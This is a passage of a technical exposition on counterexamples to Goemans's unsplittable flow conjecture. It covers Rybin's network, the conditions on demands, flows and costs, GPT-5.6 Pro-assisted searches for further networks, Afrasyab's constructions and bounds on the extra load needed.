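Rybin posted one network with one set of numbers. That left open whether the arcs with a cost could start elsewhere, and which other demands, flows and costs would also disprove the conjecture. Ge and colleagues answered both questions by rebuilding the network arc by arc.

### The tree under the network

Removing the three arcs with positive cost, s-t₁, s-t₂ and u-t₃, leaves six zero-cost arcs: s-u, u-v, v-w, v-t₁, w-t₂ and w-t₃. Exactly one of these enters each vertex other than the source s, so they form a tree rooted at s, with exactly one path from s to each terminal.

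The conjecture holds on every rooted tree. Each terminal has only one path, so its demand can't be split, and the only fractional flow is already an unsplittable routing. The loads and cost stay the same, so the allowance isn't needed.

Ge and colleagues then added arcs that they call ancestor shortcuts. A shortcut enters a terminal from an earlier vertex on that terminal's path and bypasses at least one of the shared arcs s-u, u-v and v-w. The shortcut to t₁ can start at s or u, and the shortcuts to t₂ and t₃ can start at s, u or v. Each terminal gets at most one shortcut. The terminal's path in the tree is its free path, and the path that ends with the shortcut is its paid path.

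Because no arc leaves a terminal, each shortcut adds exactly one path, which avoids the problem that ruined GPT-5.6 Pro's modules.

### Why one or two shortcuts are not enough

With one shortcut, only one terminal has two possible paths, so there are two unsplittable routings. Neither changes any load by more than that terminal's demand, which is at most D, so both are permitted. By the averaging argument, at least one of them costs no more than the fractional flow.

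With two shortcuts there are four routings. The three that send at most one of the two terminals along its free path are always permitted. If the fourth, which sends both along their free paths, is also permitted, a suitable mixture comes from choosing each terminal's path independently, taking the free path with probability equal to the terminal's free share. If the fourth is forbidden, the two terminals conflict, so their free shares add up to less than 1. A suitable mixture then sends each terminal alone along its free path with probability equal to its free share.

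Rybin's network without the arc u-t₃ is an example. All 15 units for t₃ now take the free path, and the rest of the flow stays as it was. The arc s-u still carries 24 units and has a limit of 39, so t₁ and t₂ still conflict, because together they would raise its load to 40. The fractional flow costs 20 + 18 = 38. It is a mixture of three permitted routings:

| Terminal on its free path, besides t₃ | Weight | Cost |
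|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1/3 | 30 |
| t₂ | 2/5 | 30 |
| neither | 4/15 | 60 |

The average cost is 10 + 12 + 16 = 38, as it should be, and two of the routings cost only 30.

### The eighteen ways to add three shortcuts

The shortcut to t₁ can start at two points and the shortcuts to t₂ and t₃ at three each, so the three shortcuts can be placed in 2·3·3 = 18 ways. Since t₂ and t₃ occupy equivalent positions in the tree, placements that differ only by swapping them count as one case, which leaves 12 cases. Ge and colleagues proved that only Rybin's case, which covers two of the 18 placements, can produce a counterexample, whatever the demands, flow and costs.

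| Starting points of the shortcuts | Placements | Can the conjecture fail? |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of those to t₂ and t₃ starts at v | 10 | no |
| those to t₂ and t₃ both start at s, or both at u | 4 | no |
| one of those to t₂ and t₃ starts at s and the other at u; that to t₁ starts at u | 2 | no |
| one of those to t₂ and t₃ starts at s and the other at u; that to t₁ starts at s | 2 | yes |

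Suppose first that the shortcut to t₃ starts at v. The two paths to t₃ differ only after v, while the two paths to t₁ differ only in how they leave the line before or at v. The two choices affect no arc in common, so t₁ and t₃ can't conflict. That leaves at most two conflicts, which are never enough for a counterexample. The same holds for t₂ if its shortcut starts at v.

In the next six placements, all three conflicts can occur, but only when the total free flow is smaller than every demand. The conflicts of t₁ with t₂ and with t₃ both depend on a load limit that rises with the free flow of all three terminals. Terminals t₁ and t₂ conflict only if the total free flow is less than d₁ + d₂ − D, which is at most the smaller of d₁ and d₂ because neither exceeds D. The same bound holds for t₁ and t₃, with d₃ in place of d₂. With the total below every demand, the free shares add up to less than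 1.

In Rybin's placement, t₃ puts its full demand on s-u whichever path it takes, so its free flow doesn't affect whether t₁ and t₂ conflict there. They conflict as long as the free flows to t₁ and t₂ total less than 10, and they total 9. In the other six placements, the free flows to all three terminals would have to total less than 10, but in Rybin's flow they total 14.

The remaining case to exclude is one where no pair of terminals conflicts but all three together overload an arc. Routing all three on free paths then raises some load by more than D, so the paid flows add up to more than D. A terminal's paid share is its paid flow divided by its demand, which is at most D, so the paid shares add up to more than 1 and the free shares to less than 2. Any such flow is a mixture of routings with at most two terminals on free paths, all of which are permitted.

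The theorem covers only this tree with at most one ancestor shortcut per terminal. Other trees can also lead to counterexamples.

### Four conditions on demands and flows

With the placement settled, let a, b and c be the amounts that the fractional flow sends to t₁, t₂ and t₃ along their free paths. Ge and colleagues proved that some nonnegative arc costs break the conjecture exactly when these numbers and the demands meet four conditions:

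| Condition | What it ensures | Rybin's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ + d₂ > a + b + D | t₁ and t₂ conflict on s-u | 25 > 24 |
| d₁ + d₃ > a + b + c + D | t₁ and t₃ conflict on u-v | 30 > 29 |
| d₂ + d₃ > b + c + D | t₂ and t₃ conflict on v-w | 25 > 24 |
| a/d₁ + b/d₂ + c/d₃ > 1 | the free shares add up to more than 1 | 16/15 > 1 |

If all four conditions hold, setting the costs so that sending a terminal's full demand along its paid path costs the same for every terminal gives a counterexample. If any condition fails, the fractional flow is a mixture of permitted routings, so no choice of costs gives a counterexample. When t₁ and t₃ have equal demands and equal free shares, the four conditions become the three inequalities that GPT-5.6 Pro found.

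Costs other than equal ones can work too. Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ be the costs of sending each terminal's full demand along its paid path. Compared with sending everything along paid paths, the fractional flow saves

(a/d₁)·K₁ + (b/d₂)·K₂ + (c/d₃)·K₃.

A permitted routing can send only one terminal's demand for free, so it saves at most the largest of K₁, K₂ and K₃. The costs give a counterexample exactly when the flow saves more than that. With Rybin's numbers, the flow saves 10 + 12 + 10 = 32 and the best permitted routing saves 30, so the gap is 2.

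This rule also limits how much a single cost can change. If the arc s-t₂ costs p per unit and the other two costs stay at 2, the flow saves 20 + 4p, which must exceed both 30 and 10p. So p must lie between 2.5 and 3⅓, and 3 is the only whole number in that range.

### Why only the shortcuts need a cost

As Ge and colleagues proved, costs on the other six arcs of Rybin's network would not let any more fractional flows break the conjecture.

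The reason is that each terminal has just two paths, so only the difference between their costs can affect the comparison. Suppose the arc u-v costs 1 per unit and the shortcuts cost 3, 4 and 3. The fractional flow then costs 14 + 30 + 24 + 30 = 98, and the cheapest permitted routing costs 100. For each terminal, sending the full demand along the paid path costs 30 more than along the free one:

| Terminal | Paid path | Free path | Difference | Difference per unit |
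|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 45 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| t₂ | 40 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| t₃ | 45 | 15 | 30 | 2 |

If we charge only these differences and put them on the shortcuts, we get Rybin's costs of 2, 3 and 2. This lowers the cost of every plan by 40, so the gap of 2 remains.

A difference can also be negative if the path in the tree costs more than the path with the shortcut. Zero can then replace it, as with the negative weights in the geometric argument. A search for costs on this network therefore has to cover three numbers instead of nine.

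### Which demands allow a counterexample

Ge and colleagues also worked out which demands can satisfy the four conditions for at least one choice of free flows. Write S for the smallest demand, M for the middle one and D for the largest. A counterexample exists exactly when

- S is the demand of t₂, with M and D at t₁ and t₃ in either order;
- S is more than half of D and less than D;
- M is greater than S/(3 − S/D − D/S).

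The condition for a conflict on u-v keeps the total free flow below d₁ + d₃ − D, which is at most the smaller of d₁ and d₃. If the smaller of those two were also the smallest demand overall, dividing each free flow by its terminal's demand would give shares that add up to less than 1. So t₂ must have a smaller demand than both t₁ and t₃.

The previous section derived the lower limit of D/2 on S when t₁ and t₃ have equal demands. An argument simpler than the published proof extends this limit to unequal demands. If a counterexample has one of these two demands below D, we can raise that demand to D and send all the added units along the terminal's free path. The two sides of each load condition then either stay the same or rise by the same amount, and the terminal's free share doesn't fall. The result is a counterexample with the same S and D and equal demands at t₁ and t₃, so S must exceed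 D/2 here too.

The bound on M keeps the two larger demands close together. When D is 15, it works out as follows:

| Demand of t₂ | The middle demand must exceed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 11 | 12.2 |
| 12 | 12.6 |
| 13 | 13.3 |
| 14 | 14.1 |

The bound is lowest when S is two thirds of D, which is the ratio in Rybin's network. At that ratio, M only has to exceed four fifths of D.

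A demand of 14 at t₁ is therefore possible, although it failed in the earlier example, where the missing unit came from t₁'s paid path. If it comes from the free path instead, the free flows are 4, 4 and 5, and all three conflicts remain, since 24 > 23, 29 > 28 and 25 > 24. The free shares add up to

4/14 + 4/10 + 5/15 = 214/210.

The counterexample also depends on the costs. With costs of 2, 3 and 2 per unit, the fractional flow and the cheapest permitted routing both cost 58, which the conjecture allows. With costs of 15, 21 and 14 per unit, sending any one demand in full along its paid path costs 210. The fractional flow then costs 416, and every permitted routing costs at least 420, which is more than the conjecture allows.

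### Six more sets of numbers

Ge and colleagues gave their theorems to GPT-5.6 Pro and asked for whole-number counterexamples on the same network that were not just multiples of Rybin's. After about 25 minutes, the model returned six of them, along with a recipe for the free flows:

a = d₁ − d₂, b = 2d₂ − D − 1, c = d₃ − d₂.

With these values, the left side of each load condition exceeds the right side by exactly 1, the smallest possible excess in whole numbers. Without the final −1 in the formula for b, the two sides would be equal and there would be no conflicts. The only remaining step is to find demands that make the three flows positive and the free shares add up to more than 1. Rybin's numbers fit this recipe, since demands of 15, 10 and 15 give free flows of 5, 4 and 5.

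The smallest of the six instances has demands of 9, 7 and 9. The recipe gives free flows of 2, 4 and 2, so the paid flows are 7, 3 and 7. The three conflicts follow as before:

| Arc | Fractional load | Load limit | Pair on free paths | Resulting load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-u | 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 | 24 | t₁ and t₂ | 25 |
| u-v | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 17 | t₁ and t₃ | 18 |
| v-w | 4 + 2 = 6 | 15 | t₂ and t₃ | 16 |

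The shortcuts cost 7, 9 and 7 per unit, so sending a terminal's full demand through its shortcut costs 63. At least two terminals have to use their shortcuts, which costs at least 126. The fractional flow costs 7·7 + 9·3 + 7·7 = 125.

The other five instances are:

| Demands | Free flows | Costs per unit | Fractional flow | Cheapest permitted routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 7, 5 | 98 | 99 |
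| 10, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 79 | 80 |
| 16, 12, 16 | 4, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 96 |
| 15, 12, 16 | 3, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 93 |
| 17, 12, 18 | 5, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 2 | 69 | 70 |

The last two have different demands at t₁ and t₃. In the instance with demands of 16, 12 and 16, the cheapest permitted routing costs 4.3 per cent more than the fractional flow, compared with 3.4 per cent in Rybin's.

### The smallest whole-number counterexample

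Any counterexample on this network with whole-number demands and path flows must have a largest demand of at least 9. Ge and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their conditions.

We can assume that t₁ and t₃ both have demand D, because raising the smaller of the two to D, as above, keeps all the numbers whole. In whole numbers, the two sides of a strict inequality differ by at least 1, so the load conditions become

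a + b ≤ S − 1, a + b + c ≤ D − 1, b + c ≤ S − 1.

The sum of the free shares can be written in terms of these three left-hand sides:

a/D + b/S + c/D = (1/S − 1/D)·[(a + b) + (b + c)] + (2/D − 1/S)·(a + b + c).

Both multipliers are positive, because S lies between D/2 and D. Replacing each left-hand side with its upper bound and simplifying shows that the free shares add up to at most

4 − 2S/D − (D + 1)/S.

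For this to exceed 1, we need

2S/D + (D + 1)/S < 3.

The product of the two terms on the left is 2(D + 1)/D, whatever S is. Two positive numbers with product P add up to at least 2√P. When D is 8, the product is 9/4 and the sum is at least 3. A smaller D makes both the product and the minimum sum larger. The inequality therefore fails for every D up to 8. It comes closest to holding when D = 8 and S = 6, where the sum is exactly 3.

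When D is 9, the inequality holds only for S = 7. Under the load conditions, the shares then add up to more than 1 only when the free flows are 2, 4 and 2. If either end demand drops to 8, the shares add up to at most 0.92. So the instance with demands of 9, 7 and 9 is the only one with D = 9, apart from the choice of costs.

Fractional path flows would allow smaller demands, since dividing every demand and flow by the same number doesn't affect the conditions. For example, dividing Rybin's numbers by 5 gives demands of 3, 2 and 3, with a free flow of 0.8 to t₂.

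### How rare the right numbers are

Ge and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 1.2 million choices of numbers works on Rybin's network. They say this rarity explains why nobody had found a counterexample by trying cases.

The figure is the estimated fraction, by volume, of the possible demands, free flows and costs for which the conjecture fails. The largest demand is scaled to 1, and the demands can be assigned to the terminals in any order. Each free flow can lie anywhere between zero and the terminal's demand. Only the shortcuts have costs, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are scaled to add up to 1.

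Much of the rarity comes from the costs. By Ge and colleagues' formula for this factor, about 1 in 222 cost choices works for Rybin's demands and flow. But nobody has to choose costs at random, because GPT-5.6 Pro's separation test covers all possible costs at once. On this network even the test is unnecessary, because equal costs for the three full demands work whenever any costs do.

Numerically integrating the same formula without the cost factor gives about 1 in 2,500, a figure that Ge and colleagues don't report. At that rate, the 7,626 tests in GPT-5.6 Pro's first round would have produced about three counterexamples if every test had used numbers drawn this way on Rybin's network.

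A computer could also have found the counterexample quickly by searching through small whole numbers. A terminal with demand d has d + 1 possible whole-number free flows, so demands from 1 to 9 give 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 54 combinations of demand and free flow per terminal. Three terminals give 54³ = 157,464 cases. Exactly one of them is a counterexample, the instance with demands of 9, 7 and 9.

The estimate of 1 in 1.2 million therefore applies to a search that guesses everything, including the costs. It would also change if the demands and flows were distributed differently over their ranges. The estimate is weak evidence that the numbers were hard to find once someone had the network.

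Finding the network was a larger task. Ge and colleagues count 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible sets of arcs on seven vertices with a fixed order and every arc pointing forward. Running 2,500 random tests on each set would mean solving about 5 billion small linear programs. That computation is large but possible, and it could be much smaller because many of the sets differ only in their vertex names. A researcher would still have had to guess that seven vertices were enough and that three of them should be terminals.

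*Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows* gave an equivalent form of the conjecture in 2007 that already suggested searching without costs. Martens, Salazar and Skutella also ran preliminary computations with their algorithm, which supported the conjecture. Even on a suitable network the odds are about 1 in 2,500, so a modest number of experiments could easily have missed every counterexample.

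## Counterexamples on other networks

Rybin's network consists of one rooted tree and three shortcuts, and no other placement of three shortcuts on that tree gives a counterexample. To study other trees, Ge and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Pro their theory and a general method, and it found counterexamples on more than 2,500 further networks, many of which work without a triangle of conflicts.

### From a rooted tree to a counterexample

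The method has five steps:

1. Fix a rooted tree in which no arc leaves a terminal.
2. Add one shortcut into each terminal, so that it has a free path and a paid path.
3. Write yᵢ = 1 if tᵢ goes free and yᵢ = 0 if it pays, and express every load limit as an inequality in these numbers.
4. List the permitted choices and find the flat faces of their convex hull.
5. Look for demands and a fractional flow whose free shares lie outside the hull, and set costs that separate the two.

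In the third step, a terminal matters on a tree arc only if its free path crosses the arc and its paid path avoids it. Otherwise it puts the same load there whichever path it takes. Let S be the set of terminals that matter on an arc, and let aᵢ be the free flow to tᵢ. A routing respects the arc's limit exactly when

Σ dᵢyᵢ ≤ Σ aᵢ + D,

where both sums run over S. If S has only one member, the inequality always holds, because no demand exceeds D.

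The fifth step is simplest when at most r of the k terminals can go free together. Suppose sending any terminal's full demand along its paid path costs K. A permitted routing then costs at least (k − r)·K, while the fractional flow costs (k − s)·K, where s is the sum of the free shares. The conjecture therefore fails if s is greater than r. In Rybin's network, k is 3 and r is 1.

### A network with nine vertices and four terminals

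One of the new networks has five vertices in a line (s, u, v, w and x) and four terminals. Its largest demand is 13.

| Terminal | Demand | Paid path | Free path | Paid flow | Free flow | Cost per unit on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 13 | s, u, t₁ | s, u, v, w, t₁ | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| t₂ | 12 | s, u, t₂ | s, u, v, t₂ | 1 | 11 | 65 |
| t₃ | 10 | s, t₃ | s, u, v, w, x, t₃ | 3 | 7 | 78 |
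| t₄ | 13 | s, u, v, t₄ | s, u, v, w, x, t₄ | 11 | 2 | 60 |

There are no other paths, because every arc that leaves the line ends at a terminal. All arcs except the shortcuts are free, so the fractional flow costs

60·10 + 65·1 + 78·3 + 60·11 = 1,559.

The full demand of any terminal costs 780 on its paid path.

The four arcs of the line have these limits:

| Arc | Fractional load | Load limit | Condition on a permitted choice |
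|---|---|---|---|
| s-u | 45 | 58 | always met |
| u-v | 34 | 47 | 13y₁ + 12y₂ + 10y₃ ≤ 34 |
| v-w | 12 | 25 | 13y₁ + 10y₃ + 13y₄ ≤ 25 |
| w-x | 9 | 22 | 10y₃ + 13y₄ ≤ 22 |

The condition for u-v leaves out t₄ because its 13 units cross that arc on either path. The conditions rule out three combinations of free paths, each of which exceeds a limit by one unit. Terminals t₁, t₂ and t₃ cannot all use their free paths, because their demands total 13 + 12 + 10 = 35 units. Terminals t₁ and t₄ cannot both do so because they would put 26 units on v-w, and t₃ and t₄ cannot because they would put 23 on w-x.

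It follows that at most two terminals can use their free paths. If t₄ uses its free path, t₁ and t₃ cannot use theirs, so only t₂ can also do so. If t₄ does not, at least one of the other three cannot either. Every permitted routing therefore incurs the cost of at least two full demands, so it costs at least 2·780 = 1,560, which is 1 more than the fractional flow. The routing with t₁ and t₂ on their free paths is permitted and costs exactly 1,560.

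The free shares confirm the gap:

3/13 + 11/12 + 7/10 + 2/13 = 1561/780,

which exceeds 2 by 1/780.

### An obstruction without a triangle

Only two of the six pairs of terminals conflict in this network, whereas every pair conflicts in Rybin's, and t₂ conflicts with no other terminal. As in Rybin's network, two conflicts alone could not disprove the conjecture, because t₁ and t₃ could both take their free shares from the 11/13 of the probability that t₄ leaves unused.

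The ban on t₁, t₂ and t₃ going free together is not enough by itself either, since their free shares add up to 1441/780, which is less than 2. The counterexample depends on all three restrictions, because lifting any one of them brings the free shares back inside the hull. The following mixtures, which are not in the paper by Ge and colleagues, show this, with weights in 780ths.

| Combination no longer forbidden | Terminals on free paths, with weights |
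|---|---|
| t₁, t₂ and t₃ | t₁, t₂ and t₃: 180; t₂ and t₃: 366; t₂ and t₄: 120; t₂: 49; none: 65 |
| t₁ and t₄ | t₁, t₂ and t₄: 120; t₁ and t₂: 60; t₂ and t₃: 535; t₃: 11; none: 54 |
| t₃ and t₄ | t₂, t₃ and t₄: 120; t₁ and t₂: 180; t₂ and t₃: 415; t₃: 11; none: 54 |

Each mixture uses one set of three terminals that the original limits forbid.

### The searches with GPT-5.6 Pro

The nine-vertex network came from the second of four searches for new networks. In three of them, GPT-5.6 Pro received Ge and colleagues' theory of Rybin's network. In the fourth, a control, it received only the problem, the known results and Rybin's instance.

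| Material | Request | Reasoning time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| theory | a "genuinely different" network | about 75 minutes | four terminals, cost 125 against 126 |
| theory | a network that passes a strict test of difference | about 50 minutes | nine vertices, four terminals, cost 1,559 against 1,560 |
| theory | the same strict request | not stated | twelve vertices, five terminals |
| no theory | a network that passes the strict test | limited to 75 minutes | eight vertices, three terminals, cost 58 against 60 |

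The first answer had demands of 7, 9, 9 and 9 and a tree that forks after v. Only one pair of terminals conflicted, and again at most two of the four could take free routes. But the network still contained Rybin's network. Deleting the fourth terminal leaves a vertex with one arc in and one arc out, and replacing that vertex and its arcs with a single arc gives Rybin's network with two terminals swapped.

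Ge and colleagues therefore opened a new conversation and ruled out such extensions. A network passes the strict test if it cannot be turned into Rybin's network by deleting vertices and arcs and then removing non-terminal vertices that have one arc in and one arc out. GPT-5.6 Pro answered with the nine-vertex network and a short proof that it passes. The network has two arcs leaving its source, Rybin's has three, and none of the allowed operations can increase the number of arcs leaving the source.

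Repeating this search produced a network whose five terminals have demands of 20, 20, 20, 24 and 24. Two pairs of terminals conflict, and a permitted routing can serve at most two terminals for free, but the free shares in the fractional flow add up to 49/24. The fractional flow costs 355 and the cheapest permitted routing costs 360, with both costs multiplied by 120 to make them whole numbers.

In the control, GPT-5.6 Pro returned almost a copy of Rybin's network. It added a vertex q and replaced the direct arcs from s to t₁ and t₂ with an arc from s to q and arcs from q to the two terminals. It kept every other arc and reused Rybin's demands, flows and costs. The network passes the strict test because only two arcs now leave the source and the test does not allow removing q, which has two outgoing arcs.

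Ge and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that GPT-5.6 Pro has trouble moving away from the known example without a theory to organize the search. The evidence for this is thin. They refer to "basic-setting searches" in the plural but describe only one, compared with two runs of the strict search with the theory. The prompts also differed in other ways. Only the control had a time limit, and only the prompts with the theory mentioned that the obstruction could differ in kind from Rybin's.

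### How different the new networks are

Ge and colleagues discount the control's network because merging q with the source gives Rybin's network exactly. They do not try the same operation on the networks that came from the theory, but it gives Rybin's network there too.

Deleting t₂ from the nine-vertex network and merging u with s gives Rybin's network, with v, w and x in the places of u, v and w. The line is then s, v, w, x, and terminal t₁ has arcs from s and w, t₃ from s and x, and t₄ from v and x. Rybin's demands of 15, 10 and 15 for t₁, t₃ and t₄, with his flows and costs, also give a counterexample if t₂ is deleted but u and s are not merged. The additional arc s-u then has a fractional load of 34 and a limit of 49, which no routing can exceed because the demands total 40.

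The five-terminal network is even closer to the control's answer. Deleting two of its terminals and then removing the two vertices left with one arc in and one arc out gives the control's eight-vertex network.

The strict test did not exclude networks with Rybin's network at their core, whether or not the search used the theory. The searches that used the theory did find a new way for the conjecture to fail. Without t₂, the nine-vertex network's own demands and flows no longer give a counterexample, because only the two conflicts remain. The control instead reused Rybin's three conflicts unchanged.

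### A search over ten thousand starting points

Ge and colleagues then stopped requiring novelty and asked how many rooted trees could lead to a counterexample. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 Pro had to fix each tree before choosing its shortcuts and numbers. The trees had three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices, and each terminal had exactly one shortcut.

The search defined a starting class as a tree together with the starting points of its shortcuts. It removed vertices that neither branch nor start a shortcut, then counted classes that differ only in their labels as one. This gave 10,045 classes.

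Many of the 10,045 classes of networks lead to the same inequalities. For each tree arc, GPT-5.6 Pro listed the terminals whose choice of path matters there, as in the third step of the method. In Rybin's network these lists are {t₁, t₂}, {t₁, t₂, t₃} and {t₂, t₃}. Two networks with the same lists allow the same choices for any demands and flows, so numbers that give a counterexample on one also give one on the other. The classes have only 572 families of lists, and GPT-5.6 Pro found counterexamples for 326 of these. The whole search took about 62 minutes.

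| Terminals | Starting classes | Classes with a counterexample | Tree shapes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 782 | 212 | 24 |
| 5 | 9,219 | 2,317 | 67 |
| Total | 10,045 | 2,535 | 94 |

The last column does not take into account where the shortcuts start. One of the six successful classes with three terminals is Rybin's network, and the other five have the same lists. The search also found counterexamples with more terminals. The maximum number of terminals that can go free is one or two in those with four terminals, and one, two or three in those with five.

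A separate program rebuilt all 2,535 networks and checked all 77,584 unsplittable routings with exact fractions. The check covered nearly 1.2 million load inequalities and found no errors.

The list of starting classes is complete within the stated limits, but GPT-5.6 Pro tried only a finite selection of the infinitely many possible demands and flows. The other 7,510 classes may therefore include more counterexamples, although the theorem about Rybin's tree rules this out for some of them.

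The success rate of about one class in four supports Ge and colleagues' view that a person could have found a counterexample this way. But they developed the method by working backwards from Rybin's network, so the rate does not show how likely anyone was to think of it beforehand.

### Encoding any list of forbidden combinations

Afrasyab worked in the opposite direction, starting from a list of forbidden combinations of main terminals and building a network to enforce it. He proved that such a network exists for every finite list in which each combination has at least two terminals, so that any single terminal may use a free path on its own. In his network, a permitted routing can send exactly the main terminals in a set S along free paths if and only if S contains no forbidden combination.

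All demands in the construction are 1. Each main terminal has a positive-cost direct arc from the source and a private chain of zero-cost arcs. The chain includes one arc, called a slot, for each forbidden combination the terminal belongs to. Each combination has its own extra terminal, and every path to that terminal crosses one of the combination's slots just before the end.

The fractional flow sends a quarter of each main terminal's demand along its chain and divides each extra terminal's demand equally among its slots. If a combination has m members, each of its slots carries 1/4 + 1/m. This is at most 3/4, so the limit is at most 1¾ and no slot has room for two whole demands.

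The proof has two halves:

- Suppose every member of a forbidden combination goes free. Each puts 1 unit on its slot, and the combination's extra terminal has to cross one of these slots, which then carries 2 units. The routing is not permitted.
- Suppose the terminals that go free include no complete forbidden combination. In each combination at least one member pays, so its slot is empty and the extra terminal can use it. No arc carries more than 1 unit, so the routing is permitted.

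The argument still holds when unplanned paths are considered. An extra terminal's path can follow the beginning of a main terminal's chain, but it must still finish by crossing one of the extra terminal's own slots. A main terminal's path that joins its chain partway along must use an arc with a positive cost, so the terminal's only zero-cost path is the full chain.

Because the construction is general, its networks are large. It needs 22 vertices to encode the three restrictions of the nine-vertex network: the source, four main terminals, three extra terminals and fourteen vertices at the ends of seven slots. Afrasyab notes that the number of forbidden combinations can also grow exponentially with the number of main terminals.

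The theorem does not provide counterexamples to Goemans's conjecture, because the conjecture holds when all demands are equal. If there are five main terminals and every pair is forbidden, at most one terminal can go free, although the free shares add up to 5/4. In Rybin's network, such an excess is enough for a counterexample because each terminal has only two paths, so its free share determines all its flow. In this construction, terminals can have more than two paths, so free shares alone do not determine the loads or the cost.

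### Rings with an odd number of terminals

Afrasyab created a cost gap by making the demands unequal and arranging the main terminals in a ring where each conflicts with its two neighbours. In a ring of 2k + 1 terminals, at most k can be routed at zero cost, and the triangle is the case k = 1.

The number of terminals has to be odd. If the free shares of any two neighbours add up to less than 1, the shares in the whole ring add up to less than half the number of terminals. In an even ring, half the terminals can go free, so the sum stays below the number that can go free. In an odd ring of 2k + 1 terminals, the sum can reach almost k + ½, while only k terminals can go free.

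The network with five main terminals also has five extra ones. Demands and flows are multiplied by 120 here to make them whole numbers. Each main terminal needs 102 units and receives 41 of them free, so the free shares add up to 205/102, slightly more than 2. Each extra terminal needs 120 units, which is D. Each slot has a fractional load of 41 + 60 = 101, so its limit is 101 + 120 = 221. If two neighbours both go free, the extra terminal between them brings one of their slots to 102 + 120 = 222, which is over the limit. The only sets that can go free are therefore the empty set, the five single terminals and the five pairs of non-neighbours.

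This network still satisfies the conjecture. The arc between the two slots of each chain has a fractional load of 41, so its limit is 161 when the allowance is D. An extra terminal can therefore send its 120 units along the chain at no cost. If all five extra terminals do this and every main terminal uses a path with a cost, the routing costs 5 in Afrasyab's units, which is less than the fractional flow's cost of about 8.87.

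This detour is possible only if the allowance is at least 79, or about 0.66 of D, because otherwise the arc between the slots cannot take 120 units. With a smaller allowance, every routing within the limits costs at least 1/102 more than the fractional flow.

Afrasyab calculated how far the gap can extend for each size of ring. It always disappears before the allowance reaches

(k + 2)/(2(k + 1))

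times D, which is two thirds of D for five terminals and approaches one half as the ring grows. Longer rings do worse because they need free shares closer to one half. The additional free flow raises the limit on the arcs between slots, so the detour opens at a smaller allowance. The bound applies only when all main terminals have the same demand and free share, and it does not rule out stronger networks of another design.

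AI also helped disprove a related conjecture by Liu and Reis on a form of the generalized assignment problem, which assigns jobs to machines. Bérczi and colleagues credit that counterexample to Muffatti.

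## How much extra load is needed to keep the cost down

Goemans's conjecture fails with an allowance of D, but nobody knows whether a weaker version with a larger allowance is true. That version requires a fixed number λ such that every fractional flow, on every network and for all nonnegative arc costs, has an unsplittable routing that costs no more than the flow and exceeds the flow's load on each arc by at most λD.

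If some fixed multiple of D is always enough extra load to keep the cost down, that multiple is at least 1, because Dinitz, Garg and Goemans found instances in which every unsplittable routing, whatever its cost, exceeds the fractional load on some edge by almost D. Rybin's network raises this minimum above 1.

### The lower limit from Rybin's network

In Rybin's instance, where D is 15, all three conflicts remain for any allowance below 16 and disappear at 16. The instance therefore rules out every λ below 16/15.

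With different numbers, the same network also rules out some allowances larger than D. Ge and colleagues define load limits for any multiple of D, but their four conditions apply only to an allowance of exactly D. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, extends those conditions to larger allowances.

Take demands of 40, 30 and 40, with free flows of 10, 16 and 10.

| Arc | Fractional load | Pair on free paths | Resulting load | Excess |
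|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-u | 10 + 16 + 40 = 66 | t₁ and t₂ | 110 | 44 |
| u-v | 10 + 16 + 10 = 36 | t₁ and t₃ | 80 | 44 |
| v-w | 16 + 10 = 26 | t₂ and t₃ | 70 | 44 |

With any allowance below 44, at most one terminal can use its free path, so at least two must use their paid paths. If the paid arcs cost 3, 4 and 3 per unit, sending any terminal's full demand along its paid path costs 120, so every routing within the limits costs at least 240. The fractional flow costs only 3·30 + 4·14 + 3·30 = 236. Since D is 40, this instance rules out every λ below 44/40 = 1.1.

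Reducing the free flow to t₂ from 16 towards 15 raises all three excesses from 44 towards 45. The free shares of t₁ and t₃ add up to 1/2, so the total of the three shares stays above 1 as long as t₂ receives more than 15 of its 30 units free. So for every λ below 45/40, or 9/8, some flow of this kind is a counterexample.

The ratio of 30 to 40 is the best choice. To see why, measure flow in units of D, so that t₁ and t₃ have a demand of 1 and t₂ has a demand of r, which lies between 1/2 and 1 as before. With free flows a, b and c, the three conflicts require

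a + b < 1 + r − λ, a + b + c < 2 − λ, b + c < 1 + r − λ.

The formula that gave the smallest whole-number counterexample expresses the sum of the free shares in terms of these three left-hand sides. Replacing them with their upper limits shows that the free shares add up to less than 4 − 2r − λ/r. They can exceed 1 only if

λ < 3r − 2r².

The right-hand side is largest at r = 3/4, where it equals 9/8. At Rybin's ratio of 2/3, it is 10/9. His instance reaches only 16/15 because it sends 4 units free to t₂, and approaching 10/9 would require a free flow just above 10/3.

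Unequal demands at t₁ and t₃ don't increase the allowance needed. As before, we can raise the smaller demand to D by adding flow on its free path, and this preserves the counterexample. A counterexample with a larger allowance also still requires all three conflicts. An allowance of 9D/8 is therefore enough on Rybin's network, whatever the demands, flow and costs.

In their searches, Ge and colleagues found 2,535 classes of networks that fail with an allowance of D, and some of these might need more than 9D/8. Afrasyab's rings do not raise the minimum, because their cost gaps close before the allowance reaches D.

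### Guarantees that hold on every network

For planar acyclic networks, an extra load of 2D is always enough. For general networks, Skutella gives the best guarantee without further assumptions. His routing costs no more than the fractional flow, and its load on each arc a is less than 2x(a) + D. The guarantee therefore allows any extra load below x(a) + D, which is not a fixed multiple of D.

His method extends the result for demands that divide one another:

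1. Round each demand down to the smallest demand times a power of 2.
2. Remove the difference from the fractional flow, always taking it from the most expensive path that still carries flow to that terminal.
3. Find an unsplittable routing for the rounded demands, which divide one another, without raising the cost of the remaining flow.
4. Send each terminal's original demand along the path found for it.

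The last step puts back the flow that the second step removed. It does not raise the total cost, because each terminal's new path still carried flow after the removal and so costs no more per unit than the paths that lost flow.

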